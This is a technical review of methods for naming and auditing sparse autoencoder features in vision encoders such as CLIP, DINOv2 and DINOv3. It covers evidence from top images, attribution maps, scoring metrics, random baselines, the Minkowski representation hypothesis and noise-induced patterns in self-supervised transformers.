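The images that activate a feature most strongly usually share several properties. In photographs of birds, for example, the colour and texture of a plumage pattern cover the same patches. One feature can therefore represent the colour and another the texture, even though both have nearly the same top images and are active in the same places. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of evidence reveal about a feature in *From Activation to Intervention*.

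The evaluation covered 1,000 features, each with five pairs of test images that the encoder treats as similar but that activate the feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that can read images, was given the evidence and predicted which image in each pair would activate the feature more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evidence | Birds, DINOv3 | Birds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
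|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| Top and edited images | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

The descriptions the model wrote from the top images worked less well than the images themselves in every test. Adding images with low activations helped most, by about 2 to 7 points, and takes the auditor almost no extra effort.

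The edited images come from a more elaborate method. Gu and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by a factor γ, which changes a patch token h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zd

where z is the feature's activation on that patch and d is its direction. A decoder network then turns the changed tokens back into a picture. If a bird's breast gains more spots as γ rises, the feature probably represents the density of the spots. When the model already had the top and low-activation images, the edited ones added 1 to 2 points on birds and cars, and slightly lowered accuracy for DINOv3 on ImageNet. The decoder may also draw in details that usually accompany the property, which would mislead the auditor again. Even with all the evidence, the model got at least a quarter of the bird pairs wrong. The test left out features that activate on more than 0.1% of images, so common features may be easier or harder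 to name.

Looking only at the images that activate a feature most strongly hides what it responds to more weakly, as OpenAI found with CLIP's Trump neuron. Weak activations are often much more common than strong ones, so a name that fits the top 16 images may be wrong for most of the images that activate the feature.

Some features also look coherent in their top-activating examples but stop activating after a small change in the input. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this on language models by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the same features stayed active. For rare features in TopK SAEs, the chance of staying active fell from 65% to 50% when the researchers raised the number of active features per token from 32 to 128. Common features were much more stable. A comparable check for images would crop the image slightly differently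 or change the lighting.

An auditor can also name a feature by its effects. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, give a multimodal chatbot an empty image, steer its vision encoder by increasing activations along one feature's direction, and ask the language model what it sees. The explanations improved with larger language models, and the best ones combined steering with the images that most activate the feature.

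Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a feature's top images match its effect on a model's output. They gave LLaVA, an open multimodal chatbot, a white image, turned up 1,000 features one at a time, and asked for a one-word description. They used CLIP to measure how similar each word was to the feature's 16 top images. The average similarity was 0.259 with the feature turned up and 0.212 without. For comparison, ImageNet pictures scored 0.283 with their correct category names and 0.185 with random ones. Top images therefore predict a feature's effect on the chatbot fairly well on average, but they may not for many individual features.

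### Which patches cause an activation

Attention mixes information between patches, so a feature can be active at a patch whose own pixels have nothing to do with it.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature they called "Despair" in an open version of CLIP's ViT-L/14. In one image, it activated most strongly on a patch of background floor, but that activation depended on spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature activated only when the image contained both spilled pills and a frowning face. An auditor who looked only at the most strongly activated patch might have named it "floor".

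Han and colleagues find the patches responsible by starting from the feature's activation at one token and working backwards through the SAE and the encoder's layers. At each step they divide the activation among the inputs that produced it, until every image patch has a contribution score. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

One test of the maps started with a blank image and pasted in patches from the original, beginning with those that had the highest attribution scores. The feature's activation came back much faster this way than when patches were ordered by how active the feature was at each one. The gain was modest for features whose activations were already in the right place. This test matters because attribution is an estimate, while pasting in patches actually changes the input. However, a mostly blank image looks nothing like the photographs in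 the encoder's training data, so the feature may behave differently on it.

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand to see how common the problem is. Before layer 9, they found few features whose brightest patches differed from their causes, and all of those were active only on the class token. The share of such features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Many of them represented abstract or composite concepts, such as "knight in armour" and "three". The brightest patch is a reasonable guide for most features, but an auditor can't tell from the activations alone which ones are exceptions. The researchers acknowledge that their judgments were subjective.

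### Local and wide scope

An auditor also can't tell from a name how much of the image a feature draws on. A feature named "dog" might respond to a patch of fur or to the whole animal. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) call this the feature's information scope in *Beyond Semantics*, and measure it without needing a name.

The researchers enlarge an image slightly and take two crops, the second shifted one patch down and to the right of the first. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, and only their positions and the edges of the picture differ. For each feature, the researchers compare the two activation maps over the shared patches using the earth mover's distance, which is how far the activation would have to move, on average, to turn one map into the other. They divide this distance by the diagonal of the shared area and average the result over the five images that activate the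 feature most.

A feature that responds to a dog's ear stays on the ear and scores close to zero. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the shared area is 13 × 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4, so a feature whose activation moves three patches on average scores 3/18.4, or 0.16. Ro and colleagues classified features above 0.14 in this encoder as wide in scope and the rest as local. They chose each encoder's threshold from the shape of its histogram.

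They then removed each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained linear probes on what was left. In segmentation, the probe labels every part of a scene and is scored from 0 to 100 by how well its predicted regions overlap the true ones.

| CLIP encoder | Features of wide scope | Segmentation: original / without wide / without local | ImageNet accuracy: original / without wide / without local |
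|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29% | 25.9 / 26.0 / 11.7 | 74.8% / 75.5% / 64.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 15% | 26.7 / 26.4 / 13.9 | 80.8% / 81.3% / 78.3% |
| ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 32% | 24.9 / 24.0 / 15.5 | 80.7% / 82.1% / 82.9% |

Segmentation depended heavily on the local features. The ImageNet results are less clear, because removing either group improved accuracy in the higher-resolution encoder. The local groups were also two to six times as large as the wide ones, which may partly explain why removing them did more damage.

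The wide features were most active on outlier tokens, a few patches with unusually large vectors. Earlier researchers had found that these patches tend to lie in plain background areas and that the encoder stores information about the whole image in them. This may be why a feature such as "Despair" can peak on an empty floor. For a wide feature, the auditor should ignore the patch with the highest activation and use attribution instead.

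### Scoring features by how alike their images are

With 30,000 features in a dictionary, an auditor needs some automatic way to decide which ones deserve a name. Pach and colleagues proposed the monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Their formula is

MS = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σₙ≠ₘ aₙaₘsₙₘ

where N is the number of images, aₙ is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate encoder, usually DINOv2.

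As printed, the formula gives rare features scores near zero. If a feature is active on one image in 1,000, only about one pair in a million contributes to the sum, so the score can't exceed roughly 0.000001, however similar the images are. Yet Pach and colleagues report 0.9 for a feature that responds to koalas. They presumably divided by the sum of the weights aₙaₘ instead, which gives an ordinary weighted average.

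In CLIP's ViT-L/14, the best single neuron in each tested layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The rescaling probably exaggerates this gap. An ordinary neuron takes both positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an average image is near the middle of the range and counts towards the score. Most SAE features are zero on most images, and those images don't count.

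To see whether people agreed with the score, the team put 1,000 questions to 71 online workers. Each question showed the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

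This is good evidence that the score measures how alike the top images look to people. But the workers didn't propose names or see images with weaker activations. A feature's top 16 images could be nearly identical pictures of koalas even if the feature depends on the eucalyptus branches behind them.

### Scoring names by their predictions

Chiaburu and colleagues test the name directly, using a method adapted from research on language models:

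1. They train an SAE on patch tokens.
2. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. For one feature, they take the ten images that activate it most. A language model, Gemma, reads the captions of five of them, together with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and proposes a concept.
4. Gemma then reads the captions of the other five images and of five random ones, and uses the concept to predict the activation in all 160 squares.
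5. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

For one DINOv2 feature, Gemma's proposed label was green vegetation, such as leaves and grass, and the predictions correlated at 0.76 with the true activations.

The team ran the procedure on three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer), three types of SAE, and three image collections: CUB (birds), a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and Caltech 101 (many kinds of object). This made 27 dictionaries of 12,288 features each, and the team scored about 200 features in each one. In this table, "vanilla" means a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and R² is the share of variance the dictionary explains.

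| SAE type | Features active per patch | R² | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | about 6,150 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

Good reconstruction did not reliably indicate that the names worked. A TopK SAE trained on the standard vision transformer and the bird images had an R² of 0.95 but a mean score of 0.02.

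The low scores are partly due to the procedure. Captions leave out much of what is in a picture, and Gemma can't use a texture that LLaVA doesn't mention. The predictions did depend on the captions, since shuffling them among the squares lowered the mean score for one dictionary from 0.354 to −0.014. A larger version of Gemma scored no better (0.327). For DINOv2's last layer on birds, the vanilla SAE's features scored only a little higher (0.35) than the encoder's own neurons (0.28).

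For a small human check, Chiaburu and colleagues chose two features, "branches" and "water", and asked people to name them and then predict their activations on new images. They used answers from 16 people, whose mean scores were 0.51 for "branches" and 0.63 for "water", while Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88. The researchers left out six of the 20 test images because the feature wasn't active anywhere in them. On the other 14, Gemma tended to do well on the same images as the participants (r = 0.62), but the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be weak or very strong. Both features have obvious names, so the result may not extend to features that are hard to describe.

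Across the 27 dictionaries, the researchers then compared their prediction score with the standard metrics, including reconstruction, the number of active features, the monosemanticity score, and coherence, which is the highest similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. Only three pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. For example, sparser codes went with directions that were more alike, although under the linear representation hypothesis sparse codes should go with nearly perpendicular directions. The prediction score wasn't strongly correlated with any other metric.

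Some of these results reflect the metrics more than the features. Coherence depends on a single pair of directions out of about 75 million, so one duplicate is enough to push it close to 1. The team computed the monosemanticity score with the formula as printed and got values between 0.0004 and 0.106. For every combination of encoder and image collection, the densest dictionary scored highest and the sparsest lowest, which the formula would produce whatever the features meant. The printed formula's failure to track the prediction score is therefore not evidence against the version that Pach and colleagues seem to have used.

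A defender of SAEs can also reply that these dictionaries were weak. The vanilla SAEs had about half their features active on every patch. They used about 6,000 numbers to rebuild a vector of only 384 or 768 numbers, which is easy to do without finding any structure. The image collections were also small, at roughly 4,600 to 20,000 images each, while many published SAEs use all 1.28 million ImageNet images. Consistent with this reply, the sparsest dictionaries got the best scores on average.

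But sparsity doesn't explain everything, because the TopK dictionaries were sparser than the vanilla ones and scored much worse. Even the best dictionary reached only 0.43. The experiment shows that an auditor shouldn't accept a high R² as evidence that the features mean anything, though it doesn't show that vision SAEs in general are uninterpretable.

### Comparing features with human labels

An auditor does not need a language model when people have already labelled the images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used the labels in CUB, which cover 312 bird attributes such as belly pattern, and those in COCO, which identify objects in everyday scenes.

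One method treats each feature as either on or off in an image and looks for the feature that best matches each label. It measures the match with the F₁ score, which is high when the feature is on in most of the images that have the label and in few that don't. Because SAEs can split a concept across several features, the method also allows up to three features to match one label together. A greedy procedure picks the best feature, sets aside the images it covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest.

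Suppose ten images show striped bellies. One feature is on in six of them and in two other images, so its F₁ is 2·6/(8 + 10) = 0.67. A second feature is on in three of the remaining four and nowhere else. If either feature counts as a match, the pair finds nine of the ten with two false alarms, and F₁ rises to 2·9/(11 + 10) = 0.86. This rule works when each feature covers some of the cases. Klotz and colleagues, however, explain why they combine features with an example where the rule fails, in which one feature represents stripes and another represents bellies. Both features would have to be on at once to detect a striped belly.

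A feature can match a label for the wrong reason, for example because birds with striped bellies usually sit on the same kind of branch. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In the bird pictures they changed one attribute, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and in the COCO scenes they removed one kind of object. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. Their perturbation score is

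TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Here Δ_add is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the average change in those matched to the attribute it replaced. If the matches are right, Δ_add is positive, Δ_rem is negative, and the score is high.

Klotz and colleagues then ran a test that any interpretability metric should pass. They computed each metric for trained SAEs, for an SAE with random weights, and for random activations. These are the results for CLIP:

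| Metric | Do trained SAEs score clearly higher? |
|---|---|
| Match with labels | Yes |
| Perturbation score | Yes, with the others close to zero |
| Monosemanticity score | No |
| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS), based on predicting labels from features | On COCO but not on CUB |
| CKNNA, which measures whether similar images stay close together | No, the SAE with random weights scored higher |

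The comparison is somewhat unfair to the monosemanticity score because Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole dictionaries, which they acknowledge it wasn't designed for. An auditor can still use the score to rank features within one dictionary, but shouldn't treat the average as proof that training has worked.

The two successful metrics sometimes ranked dictionary sizes differently. With TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 features, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the perturbation score declined in the largest dictionaries for three of the four SAE types. A large dictionary has more features that can fit a label by coincidence, and editing the pictures reveals some of these coincidental matches, so the researchers recommend moderate sizes.

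Linear probes trained on the same vectors matched the labels much better than any of the SAEs did, so the encoder held information that the dictionaries didn't isolate. The method also covers only labelled concepts, so an auditor can use it to check whether a dictionary has a feature for umbrellas, but not to discover a cue that nobody thought to annotate.

### What a random dictionary can do

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used more demanding baselines than an SAE with random weights. They froze either the dictionary directions or the encoder weights at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In a third baseline, they trained the dictionary directions too, but required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

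On language models, the best baselines came close to ordinary SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 to the SAEs' 0.90 on a test of automatically written descriptions, 0.69 to 0.72 on finding a known concept in a single feature, and 0.73 to 0.72 on editing one fact without disturbing others. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

The third baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some meaningful direction, far more than expected by chance in 2,304 dimensions. At the layer with the editing result above, that baseline scored 0.73, while dictionaries with fixed directions scored about 0.56. But at a later layer, all the baselines were within 0.02 of the trained SAE.

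Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to check how many an SAE recovered. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three types only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. An SAE may therefore miss a rare cue that an auditor is looking for, even if it explains most of the variance.

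Their test on CLIP was much smaller. They took the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had trained on four layers of ViT-B/32 and made copies with random weights. For features that activate on fewer than 0.1% of images, they compared pictures from four levels of activation by eye. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones. At layers 5 and 7, many trained features were hard to interpret, and the difference from the random ones was not always clear. They used no scores or independent raters, so the test doesn't establish how much better the trained SAEs were.

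The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with completely untrained ones and used dictionaries of at most 4,096 features. They also found that untrained SAEs matched labels better as the dictionary grew, which fits the explanation that large dictionaries match concepts by chance. Nobody has yet reported perturbation test results for partly frozen baselines on a vision encoder, which would show much more clearly how much training improves the features.

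### A checklist for naming features

An auditor who wants to rely on a feature's name, for instance to claim that an encoder has a "printed text" feature, can check it in four ways:

- Compare it with a random baseline. The auditor computes the same score for an SAE of the same size and sparsity with its directions fixed at random values, and for the encoder's own neurons. A score of 0.9 means little if the baseline gets 0.87.
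- Test the name on held-out images. They should include weak activations and near misses, such as a blank label or a barcode for "printed text", and they should come from the place where the system will work.
- Test what causes the activation and what the activation causes. Erasing the words from a picture should lower the feature, and adding words to a plain box should raise it. Suppressing the feature should then change the system's answer in the way the name predicts. A feature may pass the first test and fail the second if later components don't use it.
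- Repeat the training with different random starting points. The auditor looks in each new dictionary for a feature that has the same effect when removed, as Li did.

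## Reading encoders trained on images alone

DINOv2 and DINOv3 have no text encoder, so an auditor can't make a first guess at a feature's name by comparing its direction with word vectors. The features still need explaining, because developers use these encoders for spatial tasks that robots depend on, such as estimating depth and outlining objects.

### Where the names come from

Names for these features have to come from people, annotations or another model. For example, Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Terra describe DINOv3 features.

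*ClasSAE* (2026) names features by tying them to annotated class labels during training. For DINOv3, it gives every patch the label of the whole image. In a picture of a Siamese cat and an American Staffordshire terrier, the features tied to each animal's class were active on that animal. This is only one illustration, and labelling every patch this way could give features the wrong names. If Siamese cats usually sit on cushions, a cushion feature could be named after the cat.

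Features of the class token are harder to name because they have no location in the image. Gu and colleagues trace them back to patch features. They calculate how sensitive the class-token feature is to each patch and keep the patches that account for 80% of the total. For each patch feature, they then multiply its activation by the effect that a small step along its direction would have on the class-token feature. The patch features with the largest products form a short list of what supports the class-token feature, though they still need to be named themselves. Changing the patches along a weighted sum of the listed directions moved the class-token feature more consistently than following the raw gradient did.

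Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that researchers have also aligned DINOv2 with text after its training. The names then depend on how well the added text component fits the encoder. They themselves relied mostly on looking at images, and they put the whole dictionary online for others to inspect.

### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues used the Base version of DINOv2, which turns each image into 261 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers. There are 256 patch tokens in a 16 × 16 grid, one class token, and four registers. Registers are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch and hold the whole-image information that would otherwise end up in outlier tokens.

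Fel and colleagues trained an archetypal SAE on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million ImageNet images. Its dictionary has 32,000 features, of which on average eight are active per token, and it explains more than 88% of the variance in those activations. The results below therefore don't account for up to 12% of the variance.

To find out which features a task uses, they started from a linear readout, a layer that computes each output as a dot product between a token h and a weight vector w. Replacing the token with its reconstruction from the dictionary gives

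w·h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ·w)

so each feature contributes its activation zᵢ times the alignment of its direction dᵢ with the readout. Averaging over many tokens gives the feature's importance:

importanceᵢ = mean(zᵢ) × (dᵢ·w)

In a hypothetical example, a feature with a mean activation of 0.2 and an alignment of 0.5 has an importance of 0.1. A rare feature with a mean activation of 0.002 and an alignment of 3 has an importance of only 0.006, although it may determine the output on the few images where it appears. An auditor looking for a rare cue should therefore also rank features by their contribution to individual images.

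Fel and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear readouts, this measure is the best possible under the usual tests, which remove or add features and track how the output changes. The proof doesn't extend to a policy such as OpenVLA, whose later components aren't linear.

### What classification, segmentation and depth rely on

Classification used a wide range of features, while segmentation and depth estimation each used a smaller group of features with similar directions. Some of this difference probably comes from the readouts, since the ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs.

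For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three features most important for classification was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. They covered random parts of each picture and found that the activation depended mainly on the animal. When the animal was covered, the feature stopped activating, even though the background where it had been active was still visible. They suggest that spreading evidence this way helps when something hides part of the object, because the classifier averages over all the patches.

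Someone who saw only the activation map would conclude that the classifier relied on the background, which is a typical sign of a spurious cue. Removing the object while keeping the background shows whether the feature responds to the background or to the object, since a true background feature stays active. A robot using the map could also misjudge where an object is. A gripper sent to the patches where a "cup" feature is strongest could close on the table next to the cup.

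**Segmentation.** The top 50 features were all active along the edges of objects, such as an animal's ears or the side of a tower. Their directions form a tight cluster. A robot could use a linear readout to outline objects before grasping them. Glare, a transparent object or anything else that disturbs this small group of features might then shift the outlines of many kinds of object at once, though Fel and colleagues didn't test this.

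**Depth.** DINOv2 never received depth measurements in training, yet a linear readout can estimate depth from its tokens. Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways, including blurring, filtering and warping, and recorded how the 100 most important depth features changed. The features fell into three families:

- Perspective features depend on converging lines and reacted to warping.
- Shadow features depend on gradual changes in light and reacted to a filter that suppresses shadows.
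- Texture features depend on changes between fine and coarse detail and reacted to blurring.

Many features belonged to more than one family. All three kinds of cue can fail in a building where robots work. Diffuse lighting weakens shadows, a plain white wall has no texture, and lines painted on a floor can imitate perspective. An auditor could apply the same five alterations to images from the robot's own camera and measure how much the robot's depth estimates change.

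Hundreds of features were active only on registers, compared with one that was active only on the class token. The register features represent properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. These features could be useful for monitoring, because a rise in a motion-blur feature might indicate that the camera is moving too fast for its images to be reliable. A policy that passes on only the patch tokens discards the registers, but a separate monitor could still read them.

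### Doubts about the sparse linear picture

Fel and colleagues began with the linear representation hypothesis, but some of what they found didn't fit it well.

The code is partly dense, with three features active across the whole dataset. These features represent whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

The directions are also more clustered than the hypothesis predicts. For comparison, Fel and colleagues computed 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions that are spread out as evenly as possible, and no two had a dot product above 0.066 in magnitude. The trained dictionary was less evenly spread than a random one. Some pairs of its directions are almost exact opposites, such as those for white and black shirts, or for vertical and horizontal lines.

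These observations may reflect the SAE as much as DINOv2. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two opposite directions to represent a single axis from black to white. Fel and colleagues also list the opposed pairs among the findings compatible with the linear picture. They mention that the clustering could arise because an SAE reduces its error most by placing many directions where the activations vary most. The archetypal restriction may add to the clustering, since averages of real activations can't point in every direction.

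They therefore looked at the tokens without a dictionary. Within one image, a few dimensions capture most of the variation between patches, and the tokens change smoothly across an object. Patch position could have explained the smoothness, so they trained classifiers to predict position from the tokens. The smooth patterns remained after they removed the directions the classifiers used.

### Tokens as sums of mixtures

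Their alternative is the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It holds that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each made from its own group of landmark examples, called archetypes. A patch of rabbit fur might combine a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown, and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy. In symbols,

h = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 in each group i

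where aᵢⱼ is landmark j in group i, and only a few groups contribute to any one token. The possible mixtures within a group fill a region with the landmarks at its corners. The Minkowski sum of several such regions is the set of all points that result from adding one point from each.

The main theoretical argument comes from attention. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to one, so its output is a mixture in this sense. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, which gives a sum of mixtures. Fel and colleagues prove this for the attention step, but they treat the vectors being averaged as fixed, whereas a vision transformer computes them anew for each image. The proof therefore doesn't establish that all images share one set of landmarks. It also leaves out the MLPs, and it would apply equally to the attention layers of a language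 model.

They offer three pieces of experimental evidence, all from DINOv2's last layer:

- A straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. This supports the hypothesis less than it might seem to, because a Minkowski sum of such regions contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits only if different tokens use different groups, which the hypothesis allows.
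- Mixtures of about ten landmarks per image rebuilt the tokens as well as the SAE did. But the landmarks were specific to each image, while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all of them. Tokens from one image vary in only a few dimensions anyway, so ten well-chosen points may suffice whether or not the hypothesis is true.
- The landmarks fell into clusters that tended to be active together, as separate groups would predict.

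Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and point out that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the linear one and don't claim that their results contradict it. No independent test seems to have appeared. The hypothesis also has competitors, such as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), which still treats features as directions but looks for them in a quantity other than the activations. It reports that, in a small test on DINOv2 and DINOv3, the resulting features were less likely to be spurious.

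### What this would mean for steering and monitoring

If concepts are directions, moving a token further in the "rabbit" direction should keep making it more rabbit-like. If they are landmarks, the effect should peak at the landmark and then decline, because past that point the token moves away from anything the encoder normally produces.

Suppose the rabbit landmark is at (1, 0). A token at (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with the rabbit direction, and a token at (3, 0) has a dot product of 3. A monitor that uses this dot product as its score would rank the second token higher, although that token is two units away from the landmark and may not resemble any real rabbit. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, the monitor should measure the distance to the landmark instead. It would also have to cover the regions between landmarks, which no single direction describes.

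Finding the right landmarks would be difficult. A rectangle four units wide and two high is the sum of a vertical line of length 2 and a horizontal line of length 4, but it is also the sum of the same vertical line and two horizontal lines of lengths 1 and 3. Similarly, activations from a single layer don't determine which groups produced them. Fel and colleagues expect that researchers would also need the attention weights and the earlier layers.

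Directions are still worth using for now, because they account for most of the variance in DINOv2 and Gu and colleagues could use them to change class-token features predictably. As a precaution, researchers can increase the steering strength in small steps and check whether the effect reverses. A reversal wouldn't prove the Minkowski hypothesis, because later layers could also fail on unusual activations even if the linear picture were correct.

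### Recovering annotated concepts from DINOv3

An auditor can test whether an SAE finds known concepts better than simpler methods do, whatever the true geometry. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues ran this test on the Large version of DINOv3 in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on unlabelled ImageNet patches, then tested them on ADE20K, a set of scenes in which people have labelled every region as, for example, "person" or "toilet".

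For each of 151 classes, the researchers picked the single feature that best predicted which patches belonged to it. Average precision measures how consistently that feature ranks the right patches above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. Coverage is the share of classes whose chosen feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity is the share of a feature's top 16 patches that have the same label.

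| Method | Mean average precision | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means (clusters) | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA (directions of greatest variance) | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF (sums with nonnegative weights) | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

The purity scores show again how misleading top images can be. With 16,384 clusters, k-means produces very narrow groups, so each cluster's top patches look alike even though no cluster covers much of a whole class. The SAEs lead by a wide margin on the other two measures, but part of that lead could come from having more candidates than PCA, which offered only 256 directions. Beattie and colleagues did not include an SAE with random directions, so readers can't tell from the table how many matches a large dictionary finds by chance.

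The same kind of SAE scored much lower on Perception Encoder, an encoder trained with captions, reaching a mean average precision of only 0.110 even though it reconstructed the activations better. Beattie and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images alone produces representations that are easier to decompose. This is a single comparison, though, and the choice of layer may matter, since Perception Encoder's developers report that its best representations aren't in its last layer. In DINOv3, later layers gave better matches even though they were harder to reconstruct.

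Even the best dictionary had no adequate feature for 42% of the classes. In a second test, on photographs of fish with ten labelled body parts, the SAE recovered common parts much better than rare ones. These gaps matter for a robot because a cable on the floor or a hand near the gripper may likewise take up very few patches. The lack of a "hand" feature in the dictionary doesn't show that the encoder fails to represent hands, and a safety monitor would do better with a probe trained on labelled hands.

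SAEs may be more useful for finding causes that nobody has labelled. Beattie and colleagues compared pairs of butterfly subspecies that look almost identical, and ranked features by how well they separated the two. The score is

selectivity = 2 · |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images, and U/(n₁n₂) is the share of cross-group image pairs in which a given group's image has the higher activation. A score of 1 means perfect separation. In all three pairs of subspecies, the top feature matched a trait that biologists already use to tell them apart, as did at least three of the top five. The expert who judged the matches was a co-author, so a blind check would be stronger evidence. An auditor could use the same ranking on camera images from a robot's successful and failed grasps.

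### Patterns in white noise

The smoothness that Fel and colleagues saw in DINOv2's tokens may not come entirely from the image. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, gave encoders white noise, in which every pixel is random and neighbouring patches are unrelated. DINOv2 and DINOv3 still produced smooth patterns across the patches. The title refers to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds, but the encoders produced nearly the same pattern for every noise image rather than representing imaginary objects.

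The researchers examined the keys in the last layer, the vectors that attention heads use to weight each token. They found the directions along which the keys varied most and kept the leading ones whose values were similar in neighbouring patches. In the Base models, they kept 62 of DINOv2's 768 directions and 13 of DINOv3's. On ordinary photographs, these directions accounted for 53% of the variance in DINOv2 and 65% in DINOv3. The original DINO, from 2021, showed the effect only weakly.

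The pattern interferes with methods that find objects without training. One of these, TokenCut, groups patches with similar keys and draws a box around one group. When Lin and colleagues ran it on 50 noise images, it returned the same box for 46 of them with DINOv2 and for all 50 with DINOv3.

Their correction shrinks each affected direction until it varies no more on noise than a typical remaining direction. It needs one noise image and no training. The table shows how often TokenCut's box matched a real object in three photograph collections, before and after the correction. A box counts as a match if its overlap with the object's box is at least half the area the two cover together.

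| Base model | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, uncorrected | 68.7% | 72.3% | 59.0% |
| DINOv2 | 47.7% → 65.4% | 53.8% → 69.7% | 40.4% → 55.6% |
| DINOv3 | 42.5% → 68.1% | 47.5% → 73.4% | 27.0% → 58.7% |

Two controls support the explanation. Shrinking the same number of randomly chosen directions didn't help. Adding DINOv3's noise pattern to the keys of the original DINO lowered its accuracy to about DINOv3's level. Scrambling the pattern's positions before adding it lowered accuracy just as much, so the drop comes from how much of the variance these directions take up, not from the pattern's shape.

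Lin and colleagues trace the effect to the training task of predicting blanked-out patches from their surroundings. They trained two small encoders that differed only in whether they had this task. The one with the task showed the strong pattern and scored 5.6 points lower at finding objects, but it was better at classification (69.7% against 66.3%). Dropping the task would therefore make classification worse.

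This complicates the argument for the Minkowski hypothesis. Some of the smooth variation that remains after removing position could be a pattern the network imposes on any input. That can't explain all of it, since Fel and colleagues found patterns that follow the outlines of objects, and they studied output tokens rather than keys. Repeating their analysis after the noise correction would show how much of the smooth variation is left.

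For robots, the effect depends on how the software uses the features. A trained segmentation layer on DINOv3 scored 51.7 with and without the correction, and classification with a trained layer didn't change either, because a trained layer can learn its own weight for each direction. A trained depth layer should be unaffected for the same reason, though Lin and colleagues didn't test one. A robot that compares raw features to find or follow an unfamiliar object could be badly affected. On one video test, DINOv3's score for outlining the moving object rose from 22.9 to 77.0 with the correction. Developers can check for the problem by feeding the system noise images or covering the camera, and seeing whether it keeps reporting an object in the same place.

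## Testing whether image features and word features share a concept

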